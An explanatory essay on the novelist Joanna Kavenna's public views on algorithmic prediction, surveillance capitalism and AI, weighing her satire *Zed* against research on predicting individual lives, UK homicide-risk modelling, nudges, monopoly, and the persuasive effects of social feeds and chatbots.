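# Joanna Kavenna's public views on prediction, surveillance and AI

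## Who Joanna Kavenna is and where she has spoken about technology

Joanna Kavenna (born 1974) is a British novelist, essayist and travel writer. Since 2019 she has often spoken and written about companies that gather personal data to predict and influence what people do. She took a doctorate at Oxford on the poet Charlotte Mew and then spent 2000 as environment editor of the Guardian, according to Fran Bigman's profile *Joanna Kavenna* (2020). Her first book, *The Ice Museum* (2005), was a travelogue about the far North, and her first published novel, *Inglorious* (2007), won the Orange Award for New Writers. Granta named her one of its Best of Young British Novelists in 2013, and the Royal Society of Literature elected her a Fellow in 2024.

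Most of her public remarks on technology start from *Zed* (2019), her fifth novel, a satire about a near-future company called Beetle. According to a 2020 review in Commonweal, Beetle dominates the United States and Western Europe and shares the rest of the world with a Chinese rival. The critic Suzi Feay writes in *Beetle invasion* (2019) that the company runs, among other things, the main form of transport, all telecommunications, the surveillance cameras and a currency that has replaced ordinary money. Its wristbands tell people when to eat, drink or calm down. Governments and newspapers still exist in name. Beetle controls people chiefly through the lifechain, a forecast of what a person will most probably do, computed from their past actions. Early in the book, the lifechain fails to predict that a man named George Mann will murder his wife and two young children, and a police robot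 looking for Mann shoots an innocent man instead. Other people then begin to act out of character too. Beetle labels all such events "Zed", which Kavenna has described as "the stuff we can't predict". The company responds by rigging the information people receive and by introducing Bespoke, a simplified language meant to remove ambiguity from speech, but nobody can understand anybody in Bespoke, and it fails.

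In her next novel, *Seven (Or, How to Play a Game Without Rules)* (2026), an unnamed protagonist goes to the Greek island of Hydra to learn about a fictional ancient board game from a poet who is also a dentist.

### Three terms

Algorithmic prediction means using software trained on past data to estimate what a person or group will do. The software finds patterns in the data (for example, that people who bought a cot tended to buy a pushchair within the year) and uses them to estimate how likely a new person is to do something. The result is a probability, even when the company selling it presents it as fact. Beetle's lifechain is a fictional example that works on one person at a time.

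Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gave the name "surveillance capitalism" to a business model that turns records of people's behaviour into predictions for sale. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, she starts from an older idea that capitalism grows by taking things from outside the market and turning them into commodities. Surveillance capitalism does this with ordinary experience. According to The Intercept's (2019) summary of her book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the product is "predictions about your future sold to the highest bidder", and the user is only an input. Zuboff therefore considers it too weak to say, as people often do, that the user of a free online service is the product. Buyers pay for the predictions because they hope to alter that future. The term therefore covers influencing behaviour as well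 as predicting it, and a critic could accept Zuboff's account of one while doubting her account of the other.

In behavioural economics, a nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes one option more likely without forbidding the others, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Kavenna uses the verb more loosely. In *Wittgenstein for Robots*, her review of Jeanette Winterson's essays on AI, she describes a web where "algorithms nudge us and guide us around", a phrase that could cover search results and driving directions.

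### What she has written

Kavenna states her views most fully in a written exchange with the poet Jana Prikryl, which the books website Literary Hub published in 2019 and still has online in full. The editor John Freeman put the two writers in touch that autumn, and they questioned each other by email about their latest books. Kavenna explains what she meant by Zed, how she thinks technology companies influence choice, and why she invented Bespoke. Because she had time to choose her words, the exchange is better evidence of her views than a remark in a live discussion.

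Even this text needs some care, because Literary Hub uses a few sentences from the conversation as pull quotes without naming the speaker. Prikryl wrote one of them, "Feeling is inherently hyperbolic!", about poetry, but it appears directly above a long answer by Kavenna and sounds like something a satirist might say.

Bigman's profile, published in March 2020, is also available in full at Literary Hub. Bigman met Kavenna in the summer of 2019 for a walk around the gardens of Rousham House in Oxfordshire, and again on another day in Oxford. Since *Zed* is partly about how computers handle speech, Bigman tried an AI program for the transcription and got pages of nonsense. Most of the profile's discussion of technology is Bigman's own reading of *Zed*, and the direct quotations are largely about fiction, Oxford and the pressure that society puts on a character. Zuboff's book came up on the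 walk, but Bigman does not report what Kavenna thought of it.

*A Few Selected Essays*, on Joanna Kavenna's website, adds two Guardian pieces from the same period, one on surveillance and one on Zuboff, and a New York magazine article about the robots of Milton Keynes, an English new town. It also includes a conversation in Granta's online edition with Peter Pomerantsev, who writes about propaganda. Granta's *Peter Pomerantsev* page advertises the conversation with a line that begins "We are real in an unreal reality", without attributing it to either of them. The philosophy and music festival HowTheLightGetsIn prints the same line above its biography of Kavenna. This makes it more likely that she said it, though the biography is publicity and gives no source.

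After 2020, much of her published comment on AI is in book reviews for the Literary Review, a London monthly. The Winterson piece appeared in the August 2021 issue. *The Machine Who Knew Too Much* reviews *These Strange New Minds*, a book on language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) by the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. The review refers back to a 2023 open letter, so it must have appeared after that. Two more reviews followed in 2026. *The Ghost in the Machine* covers the historian Jill Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, and *Machine Yearning*, published in December, covers Mike Jay's history of ideas about joining brains to machines. Some of these reviews are paywalled after the opening paragraphs.

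Kavenna is a generous reviewer who spends much of her space relaying other people's arguments. Her Lepore review includes the complaint that governments and corporations are replacing democratic deliberation with "prediction by calculation", but both the complaint and the phrase are Lepore's. Likewise, Jay, not Kavenna, calls the predicted merger of humans and machines "a matter of faith". She introduces both books warmly and may well agree with them, but that is weaker evidence of her views than a claim she makes herself. The reviews also contain some claims of her own. In 2021 she wrote that "AI largely involves mimicking and modelling, not pondering the meaning of life". In the Summerfield review she describes language models as "prediction machines" that guess the next word or symbol in a sequence, and adds that the gibberish they used to produce was quickly disappearing.

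Her longest account of machines and language comes from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when the talking software most people knew was an error-prone voice assistant. It would be unfair to read that account as a verdict on the language models of 2026 or to credit her with foreseeing them.

In January 2026 she published two essays that are mainly about fiction. One, for the New Statesman, is about games in novels. In the other, for the Guardian, she asks whether novelists foresaw the present or helped to bring it about. The Guardian Weekly printed the second essay on 16 January as *The fiction that read our future reality*.

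### Broadcasts, podcasts and panels

Kavenna has said a good deal more aloud than in print. The main guide to what she has said is the *Talks & Interviews* page of her website, which lists undated links roughly from newest to oldest. One directly relevant item is an interview about data and privacy for How To Academy, a London talks organisation. The best guess for its date is spring 2020, because it is listed between a BBC programme on George Orwell from March 2020 and an episode of the Granta podcast from early in that year's lockdown. The order of the list is not strict enough to confirm this, since Bigman's profile of March 2020 appears below a radio interview from 2019.

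For the university events the source is Oxford Talks' page *Joanna Kavenna*, which gives times, titles and speakers.

| Date | Occasion | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Woman's Hour*, BBC Radio 4 | Audio |
| Early 2020 | Granta podcast, episode 99, with Josie Mitchell, on *Zed* | Audio and a short summary |
| Probably spring 2020 | How To Academy interview on data and privacy | Audio |
| 5 March 2024 | Oxford panel, "What the hell is going on with the AI Apocalypse?", with Eliane Glaser, David Malone and Laurence Scott | Listing only |
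| 16 May 2024 | Oxford panel, "What the hell is going on with Reality and Truth?", with Eliane Glaser, Benjamin Markovits and Phil Tinline | Listing only |
| 12 February 2025 | Conversation with John Bowers, Principal of Brasenose College, Oxford | Listing only |
| Undated, probably 2024–25 | HowTheLightGetsIn panel, "Stories of Unreality", with Josh Cohen, Martha Fiennes and Jonny Thomson | Video |
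| 2026 | *Start the Week*, BBC Radio 4, on biology, technology and AI | Audio |
| 2026 | *All in the Mind*, BBC Radio 4 | Audio |
| 2026 | Spectator, TLS and How To Academy podcasts, around the publication of *Seven* | Audio |

Organisers write the titles of events and publishers write the summaries of podcasts, so neither should be taken as Kavenna's opinion. The title of the March 2024 panel, in particular, could make her sound as if she expects AI to end in catastrophe. When she raises the subject herself, at the start of the Summerfield review, she treats the apocalypse as a question and complains that so many of the answers on offer sound "quite weird", "quite evil" or both. The Granta summary mentions a "psychic threat" from technology companies, which fits what she wrote to Prikryl that year or the year before, but the wording is the magazine's.

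Her characters' opinions aren't a reliable guide to her own views either. In *Zed*, Guy Matthias, the head of Beetle, complains that humans suffer from "excessive randomness" and spoil beautiful systems. Kavenna finds this unpredictability fascinating, and she wrote Matthias to make fun of people who talk like that.

### Exaggeration as a method

Kavenna speaks about technology as a novelist and satirist. She told Prikryl that *Zed* was meant as a "kind of parallel version of our society", and that she had "just very slightly exaggerated" what was already there: software that listens to conversations and anticipates desires, wristbands that record data, driverless cars, algorithms that look for crimes before they happen, and drones. Each of these had some real counterpart in 2019. She exaggerated how far they went and how much one firm controlled. She also argued that "the more realistic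 the writing, the weirder it has to be", because the reality it describes is so odd.

The habit carries over into her journalism. *Machine Yearning* opens with a man she met who wore an amulet with a number to call if he died suddenly, so that someone could freeze his brain for later uploading. Kavenna asked him whether he would like to keep his memories of despair and grief. She then asked what body he would choose, and suggested "a mechanical bird, an amphibious vehicle, a kettle". The man remembered an urgent call. Kavenna leaves readers to notice that the kettle is a joke, while the question about grief is a serious one for anyone who thinks a person is a file that can be copied and edited.

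This way of writing makes her less precise. In the Winterson review she explains artificial general intelligence as the theory that machines will one day become autonomous and "Siri doesn't want to be friends with us anymore". Most researchers use the term for a system that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Her joke conflates that competence with autonomy, but a system could be that competent and still do as it was told, and a far less competent one could escape its owners' control. Her comic images are therefore best read as signs of what worries her. The claims to test are in the plainer sentences around them, where she says what companies are trying to do and why she thinks people will keep surprising them.

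## Why she thinks people cannot be fully predicted

Kavenna argues against prediction in only a few sentences of her exchange with Prikryl. She uses "digital-Pythagoreanism" to mean the belief that a human being is a mathematical object that the right system could perfect. (The Pythagoreans were ancient Greek philosophers who held that everything is ultimately number.) In the Literary Hub text, she says this vision "doesn't really work" because humans are "too fascinating, complex, unpredictable". Because Beetle believes its system is perfect, it cannot treat failed forecasts as ordinary mistakes and labels them Zed instead.

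Kavenna calls Zed "a category indicating uncertainty". Statisticians have a similar category, the residual, which is the difference between what a model predicts and what happens. They expect residuals and use their size to judge how far to trust the model. Beetle instead treats every residual as a fault in the person. This satire is a fair criticism of anyone who sells forecasts as facts. But calling an act Zed shows only that Beetle failed to foresee it, not that nobody could have. A man's resignation may astonish his employer but not his sister.

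Calling people "unpredictable" only restates her conclusion, so her argument depends on their being "complex". Complexity usually limits how far ahead a forecast can reach, without making forecasting impossible. The weather is complex, and forecasts are good for several days but poor for next month. People may be similar, in which case the useful questions are which acts can be predicted, how far ahead and with how much error.

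A reader could take three different claims from her remarks:

- Some human acts are unpredictable in principle, whatever data anyone collects.
- The systems now in use predict individuals badly.
- Acting against someone because of a prediction is unjust, even when such predictions usually come true.

Her words best support the claim about present systems, since "doesn't really work" describes how well they perform. She leans towards the view that people are unpredictable in principle when she adds that no language can capture "even one minute of reality", but she offers no argument for it. One possible argument is to imagine a woman determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone forecasts for her. No forecast she hears can be right, however much data went into it. This limit is real but narrow, because the forecaster can avoid it by not telling her the forecast.

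Readers have to supply the claim about injustice themselves. Prikryl gave Kavenna a chance to make it when she called the prosecution of future crimes in *Zed* "chilling", compared it with FBI sting operations, and asked whether society was really in danger of becoming like the novel. Kavenna talked about language and Orwell in reply and did not return to punishment. Kavenna does object that companies interfere with free will, but that objection is about influencing people, and it would hold even if nobody were punished because of a forecast.

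She also complains about star ratings, and asks how many stars the birth of a child should get. A rating would leave out everything that mattered to the parents, but a forecaster may not need any of it. A hospital can predict how many babies it will deliver next month without knowing what any birth was like.

### A test that is right 99% of the time

Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million will commit a certain crime next year. The police run a test on everybody that gives the right answer for 99% of the people who will commit the crime and 99% of those who won't. It flags 99 of the 100 future offenders, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. About 99% of the 10,098 people flagged are innocent.

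The test is still informative, because someone on the list has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of committing the crime, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the average resident. That might justify offering help, if the help is cheap and nobody minds receiving it, but it could not justify an arrest.

Forecasting for the whole city is much easier. Someone who knows only the usual rate can predict about 100 offences next year. If the offences are independent, the actual number will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. The forecaster can do this without knowing who will offend, because the individual surprises largely cancel out in the total.

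This weakens the comfort that *Zed* seems to offer. Many businesses need only the forecast for the group, so a company that watches people can make a great deal of money even if individuals remain as surprising as Kavenna says. For example, if an advertiser finds an audience in which 2% of people buy instead of 1%, its sales per advertisement double, though it is still wrong about 98 people in every 100.

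### How a life turns out

The best-known test of whether researchers can predict individual lives supports her view. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition built on a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back some of the answers to score the predictions.

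On the usual scale, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model that used four facts about each family. The choice of technique made little difference, and the teams tended to get the same families wrong.

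Several of the same researchers, led by Ian Lundberg, then interviewed 40 of the families and published the results in 2024 as *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. Some of the prediction error came from having too few cases to learn the best rule from. The rest came from information missing from the data, including events that happened after it was collected. Better software can reduce the first kind of error, but it can't supply the missing information.

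More data seems to help with predicting some outcomes. In a paper published online in 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers of jobs, income, addresses and medical diagnoses. They used it to predict whether people would die within the next four years, and it beat earlier methods by a wide margin. Early death depends heavily on health and age, which the registers record well, so predicting it is quite different from predicting what a person will choose to do. Still, the Danish result is a reason not to treat the American one as universal, and Salganik and colleagues wrote only of "practical limits" in "some settings".

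### The next choice in an experiment

The strongest evidence against Kavenna concerns predictions over a much shorter timescale. Marcel Binz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by further training a Meta language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In a typical task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns which pays better. Centaur receives the instructions and the participant's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

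Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data had been kept out of its training, and it beat specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Its average score corresponds to a probability of roughly 64% for the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did well when they changed the story around a task or gave it a new kind of task. Its success with new people across so many tasks counts against the view that human choice has no mathematical pattern. But it was predicting what someone would do seconds later, from only a few options, and it still left much of the unpredictability that Kavenna calls Zed.

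Critics have mostly attacked the broader suggestion that Centaur captures how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could recall a string of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. That matters less for prediction, because a model can predict people's choices correctly even if it works differently from a human mind. Wei Liu and Nai Ding's criticism is more relevant. When they replaced the task instructions with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers that suited the original task. A model that relies on familiar patterns could fail when circumstances change, which is when most of the surprises in *Zed* happen.

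Other researchers have tried to simulate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The simulations matched about 69% of the real answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers. The 85% figure that newspapers often quoted is the ratio of these two numbers. Kavenna might be more interested in the 81%, because it means that people changed nearly a fifth of their answers within two weeks.

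In 2025, Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran a harder test, building "digital twins" of survey respondents from detailed personal data and comparing them with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins got about 75% of answers right, but simulations given only a person's demographic details did equally well. Most people answer many questions alike, so a model can score highly by predicting the group's typical answers. The correlation between twin and person, which measured how well the twins captured differences between people, was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, although the personal data did improve that figure.

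These projects used language models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist, so the scores may understate what is possible. Even a much better score would measure only how well a model predicts a person's questionnaire answers over days or weeks, not what that person will do over the next ten years.

### The Ministry of Justice's homicide research

Kavenna listed "pre-crime algorithms" among the things she had only slightly exaggerated. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch disclosed a British project that sounded similar, the "Homicide Prediction Project". Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* drew on documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to Statewatch, Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people.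 The documents described information on mental health, addiction and disability as likely to have "significant predictive power", and referred to the system's "future operationalisation".

The Ministry of Justice had already given Statewatch a milder account. In its reply to the group's questions, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the ministry wrote that the work was for research only, that nobody would use the scores on individuals and that the police data covered only people with convictions. The two accounts of the data conflict, perhaps partly because a convicted person can also appear in police files as a victim or a witness. The published documents don't show whether this is the reason. The ministry later renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data*.

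The ministry published its results on 16 December 2025 in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a full probation risk assessment before 2015. The researchers used what officials knew about each person at that date to estimate who would be convicted of homicide or other serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. Overall, 4.2% were convicted of such an offence (4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women).

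About 1 in 5 of the men whom the preferred model flagged later received such a conviction. The researchers give a rate of 1 in 15 for women, but it was nearer 1 in 22 on data that the model had not seen. The model classified 93.5% of the men correctly, but predicting that no man would offend would have been correct for about 95.5% of them. The rarity of offending only partly explains why so many of the flagged men were not convicted. With 4.5% of men offending, the imaginary 99% test would be wrong about roughly one in six of the men it flagged, while the ministry's model was wrong about four in five.

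Like the test in the imaginary city, the model has some use even though it is wrong about most of the people it flags. A man on its list was about four times as likely as the average man in the study to commit serious violence. The best predictors for men were violent incidents in prison, especially assaults on staff. More elaborate methods hardly improved on logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. On the main measure, where random guessing would score 0.045, the preferred model scored 0.139 and logistic regression 0.137. The two police forces' data covered only about 8% of the cohort, and adding it did not improve the ministry's predictions. The health information that had alarmed Statewatch was a weak predictor, and no health variable was among the 100 best for men.

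Setchi and colleagues explain the errors in terms close to Kavenna's. They say serious violence depends on how people react to situations they may or may not meet, so "such models could never reach perfect precision". They still want to improve the models, and recommend using prison behaviour and newer methods in future risk tools. They also think police forces could build their own tools for people with convictions.

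The research project ended without becoming a working tool, but officials already score individuals with older tools. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* counts 9,420 reoffending assessments in one week from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which has been in use since the early 2000s. Statewatch calls OASys AI, but McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, say it isn't, because it relies on conventional statistical scoring. Either way, it makes algorithmic predictions that can influence sentence plans and supervision. In July 2026 McClory-Tiarks and colleagues wrote that OASys was due to be replaced that year, that probation still made limited use of AI, and that AI-based risk prediction was a possible future step. The government is also planning "preventative analytics" for youth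 justice, but in March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the advisory panel for it did not yet exist, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime Prevention* (2026).

As in *Zed*, a forecast can change how the state treats a person who, in most cases, would not have done what was predicted. But none of this amounts to prosecuting people for future crimes, as Beetle does. Everyone in the homicide study had already been convicted of something.

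### Predictions that make themselves true

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the moral argument that Kavenna leaves out. In the podcast *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), about her book of the same name, she asks listeners to imagine a job applicant whom software rates as unemployable. Other employers use the same software, or software trained on much the same data, so they reject him too. He stays out of work, and the software's seller counts its prediction as correct.

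If this happens often, a low error rate is poor evidence that people are predictable. Kavenna trusts people to surprise the system, but Véliz describes how a system could deny them the chance. Zed would shrink even though nobody understood the applicant any better. Kavenna came close to this idea in her talk with Bigman, when she spoke of characters who struggle against "an often insidious society that is telling them what they are". But she was talking about novels in general and did not apply the idea to software.

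Véliz concludes that a prediction about an individual works as "a verdict, a sentence". She would keep such predictions out of decisions about jobs and grants, and above all out of the justice system. She accepts forecasts about populations, for public health or supply chains, where the arithmetic also favours forecasting. Her objection to predictions about individuals does not rest only on the arithmetic, because it would still apply to a test that was nearly always right.

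Her evidence is weaker than her argument. The applicant is hypothetical, though she also mentions a real man whose ordinary job applications always fail, while senior people in technology who know his work make him excellent offers. She thinks his unusual CV is probably to blame, but she doesn't know, and his story also shows that a person can get round the software. Some predictions also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Setchi and colleagues note that the riskiest people on probation already get more supervision and support. Some of the men their model wrongly flagged may have stayed out of trouble for that reason.

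These decisions would involve prediction even without software. A probation officer who decides how closely to supervise someone is also guessing what that person will do, and Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries in which structured tools predicted violent reoffending better than professional judgement alone. If only accuracy mattered, Véliz's rule could leave people on probation worse off. Her stronger argument is that people should be able to challenge forecasts about them. Prisoners told Statewatch that they could not correct false information held in the current system, which would be unfair even if its scores were usually right.

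## How she thinks technology companies steer choice and language

Kavenna objects to prediction mainly because companies use it to influence people. While discussing the flâneur, the idle stroller of modern city literature, with Prikryl in the Literary Hub exchange, she pointed out that such a walker makes choices all the time, "down this street, or that street", and compared this to Borges's story "The Garden of Forking Paths". She said that now that digital reality seeps into the physical world, the path still forks but "we are nudged one way, or another". She imagined a city where one street turns into another and the walker keeps being directed to "another massive shop". She asked whether people can "really be free when reality morphs around us, seeking to influence our desires".

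Ordinary streets influence people too, since somebody decided where to put the bridge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word "nudge" in 2008, argue that there is no neutral way to lay out a choice, and that a nudge must be easy to avoid. Kavenna's walker is redirected "however much we try to resist", so by their definition she is describing something stronger than a nudge. Her city is also harder to object to than a real one. Everybody on a real street gets the same street and can complain to the council, but an online feed can differ for each person, and users don't see what it leaves out.

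In her question, she complains that companies change both what people want and what they can do. When a street turns into another street, the walker still wants the same things but has one fewer place to go.

### Snowden and Zuboff

Kavenna told Prikryl that the hopes of the early web "are darkening into turnkey totalitarianism". She credited the phrase to Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. A turnkey system is one that is delivered ready to use. Snowden warned that year that a future leader could "flip the switch" on existing surveillance, and called the result "turnkey tyranny". William Binney, an earlier NSA whistleblower, spoke of a "turnkey totalitarian state" in 2012.

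The worry is about who might inherit the records, so it doesn't depend on accurate forecasts. A government that wants to know who attended a demonstration can look up which phones were there. Snowden was talking about the NSA, a state agency, and Kavenna stretches his phrase to cover the whole web. But much of what the NSA collected came from companies such as Google and Facebook. Rob Lucas, writing in New Left Review, suggests that huge stores of data seemed less troubling when they belonged to "people with whom one tacitly identifies".

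In October 2019 the Guardian published Kavenna's interview with Zuboff, under a headline that quotes Zuboff calling surveillance capitalism "an assault on human autonomy". Kavenna made a similar claim that autumn, when she told Prikryl that technology companies "seek to intrude on individual subjectivity, free will". The two also appeared on a panel called "Metropolis untamed", which the Institute of Art and Ideas lists without a date. They differ on how well the system works. Zuboff studied at Harvard with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who thought that rewards could shape almost anything people do, and she fears that companies are now putting that idea into practice. Kavenna also fears the attempt but doubts that it can succeed.

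Beetle is a near-monopoly, but Kavenna did not talk to Prikryl about competition. The short descriptions of her Granta and How To Academy podcasts don't mention monopoly either, though Granta lists "the blurring of citizen and consumer" among the topics. That blurring would matter most under a monopoly. Citizens can vote against a decision they dislike, but consumers can only take their money elsewhere, which Beetle's customers can hardly do.

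### Why worry about a company that can't predict people?

If people are as unpredictable as Kavenna says, it is not obvious why she should fear companies that try to predict them. The best reply is that companies can steer a crowd without accurately predicting what any one person in it will do.

Suppose 10,000 people a day reach a fork and half go each way. A shop on the left-hand street puts up a brighter sign, and 52% now turn left. The shop gains customers because 200 more people pass it every day, or 73,000 a year. The walkers are still almost as hard to predict as before, since guessing "left" for every one of them would be right only 52% of the time.

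Real nudges have effects of about this size. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos pooled 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals, largely because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

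A company that controls people's options doesn't need to predict their choices. If it closes the right-hand street, everybody turns left, including those whose choice it would have predicted wrongly. It can also charge people to use one of the streets. In Privacy Guides' *Interview with Carissa Véliz, Author of "Privacy is Power" and "Prophecy"* (2026), the interviewer recalls an article in which Véliz asked, "If AI is predicting your future, are you still free?", and mentions her example of personalised insurance rates. An insurer that charges a woman more for driving at night may keep her at home, even though she wants to go out as much as before.

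Default settings work in a similar way. A US court found that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In a 2025 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues made Google users actively choose a search engine. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so most people did prefer Google. But when the researchers changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention.

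### Doctorow's objection

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, thinks critics such as Zuboff are worried about the wrong thing. On his website, Craphound, he introduced his short book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) as a critical response to her. He doubts that the companies "are really as good at manipulating our behavior as they claim to be", since they sell advertising and so have a reason to exaggerate. The Oxford Internet Institute, announcing a talk he gave in July 2020, asked whether the story of mass manipulation was "AI snakeoil" recycled from the industry's own boasts. Doctorow argues that much of what looks like persuasion is only good targeting, as when a company advertises nappies in a maternity ward to people who already need them.

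"The weapon they have is not an influence machine," he said on the podcast Machines Like Us. "I think it's a monopoly." In Craphound's *How Big Tech Monopolies Distort Our Public Discourse* (2020), he explains that the difference matters because competition law can reduce companies' power if it comes from monopoly, but if they really could use data to take away free will, breaking them up would only produce more companies that could do it.

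Doctorow also explains bad public debate without appealing to mind control. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *What Big Tech does to discourse* (2020), he points out that nobody can personally check the research on vaccines, distance learning and microplastics, so people rely on regulators to hear rival experts and decide. He argues that a few dominant companies can bend that process more easily than hundreds of small ones, which gives the public good reason to distrust the result. He still considers surveillance harmful, and in the Tanner Humanities Center's *Enshittification*, a podcast about a later book of his, he blames unchecked commercial surveillance for the loss of privacy.

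Doctorow's objection is a serious problem for Kavenna's claim about desires, for which she gives no evidence. It weakens her picture of the shifting streets much less, because a monopolist is the company best placed to move them. Doctorow could even cite a joke in *Zed*. According to Bigman, Guy Matthias uses BeetleInspire, the program that rigs the information people receive, to try to make his estranged wife leave her boyfriend, and he fails. Beetle has more control over people through the transport and money they can't do without.

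But Doctorow separates monopoly from influence too sharply. If ten companies each ran a feed with a different slant, the small effects would partly cancel out, but a single dominant feed would push all its users the same way.

His remedy is making slow progress in the American courts. Judges ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search (August 2024) and parts of advertising technology (April 2025). The court's remedy in the search case restricts Google's default deals but lets it keep its Chrome browser, and both sides appealed against it in early 2026. Meta won its case in November 2025, when a judge found that it had no current monopoly in personal social networking, and the Federal Trade Commission appealed in January 2026.

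### How much feeds and chatbots change people's views

In an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues measured some of the influence that Kavenna and Doctorow disagree about. They recruited 1,256 users of the social network X before the 2024 US election and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. For ten days, some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about as much in the second, roughly the amount that American feelings had changed in three years.

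Two points is a small change for one person, but the extension produced it without a psychological profile of anybody. It changed only the order of the posts, which makes the experiment a fair test of Kavenna's shifting street. The effect may not be general. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no detectable change in polarisation, although removing an algorithm altogether is a different change from filtering out a particular kind of post.

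Chatbots can have a larger effect, at least on people who agree to talk to them. In a 2025 study, also in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. In the most persuasive set-up, people's agreement with the chatbot's position rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after some of the conversations, about two-fifths of the effect remained. The chatbots persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions got more of their facts wrong.

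Using information about the individual added less than one point. That supports Doctorow, because it suggests a company doesn't need years of someone's private data to persuade them. But the question isn't settled, because a smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published the same year, found a clear advantage for a chatbot that was given its opponent's age, sex and politics. Participants in both studies were also paid to take part, whereas people at home can close the window. Chatbots from late 2026 may be more persuasive than the older ones tested.

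Companies can influence opinion, sometimes by a politically important amount, but the best evidence doesn't show them controlling what individuals want. Kavenna's worry about the forking path is reasonable if it means that somebody else arranges the choices and profits from a small shift in the average. Her suggestion that the walker may no longer be free goes further than the evidence.

### Bespoke and the star rating

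Kavenna's argument about language also begins with companies' wish to remove uncertainty. Beetle wants the language Bespoke to be "clear and precise, like maths", but she told Prikryl that it fails partly because "words echo with associations". Bigman quotes a Beetle employee's attempt at a conversation in Bespoke with the company boss's digital assistant, which includes the line "Can you always? Every day! More can you?"

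Some simplified languages work. After two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, aviation authorities restricted the word "take-off" to giving or cancelling the actual clearance, so that a pilot could not mistake another message for permission to go. The rule works because pilots and controllers need to say only a limited number of things and have trained to say them one way. Kavenna's criticism applies to a company that wants the same precision when people talk about love or grief.

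She makes a similar complaint about star ratings, which she calls "mathematical small-ism". They help someone choose a kettle, but the number may begin to replace the experience it was supposed to summarise. Zuboff sees a comparable process in the market. In Nesta's *Shoshana Zuboff*, she draws on the historian Karl Polanyi, who described how capitalism turned human life into "labour" and nature into "land".

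Kavenna also sees a political danger. "All oppressive-utopian regimes", she told Prikryl, try to redefine language and, if they can, to control consciousness. She cited Orwell and two other writers, and said that Orwell understood language games as "the power of mind over mind". In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the ruling party is developing Newspeak, a language with so few words that nobody will be able to express a rebellious thought. Orwell feared that such a project might succeed, whereas Bespoke is funny because people can't even communicate in it.

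Victor Klemperer, a Jewish professor who survived the Nazi period in Dresden, wrote *LTI* (1947) about the language of the Third Reich. He noticed that even opponents of the regime picked up its favourite words and phrases through repetition. "Fanatical", for instance, became a term of praise. Owen Barfield's *Saving the Appearances* (1957), which is more about perception than politics, argues that shared habits of thought partly make the world people see, and that modern people mistake their own models for the things themselves. Kavenna doesn't say what she took from Barfield, but Beetle makes that mistake when it treats the lifechain as the person.

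Her argument is most plausible in the form Klemperer gives it. Repetition can make some phrases come to mind more easily than others without anybody noticing, and this doesn't require a police state. Few linguists think that a missing word makes a thought impossible, since people can describe what they have no word for or invent one.

### What language models overturned

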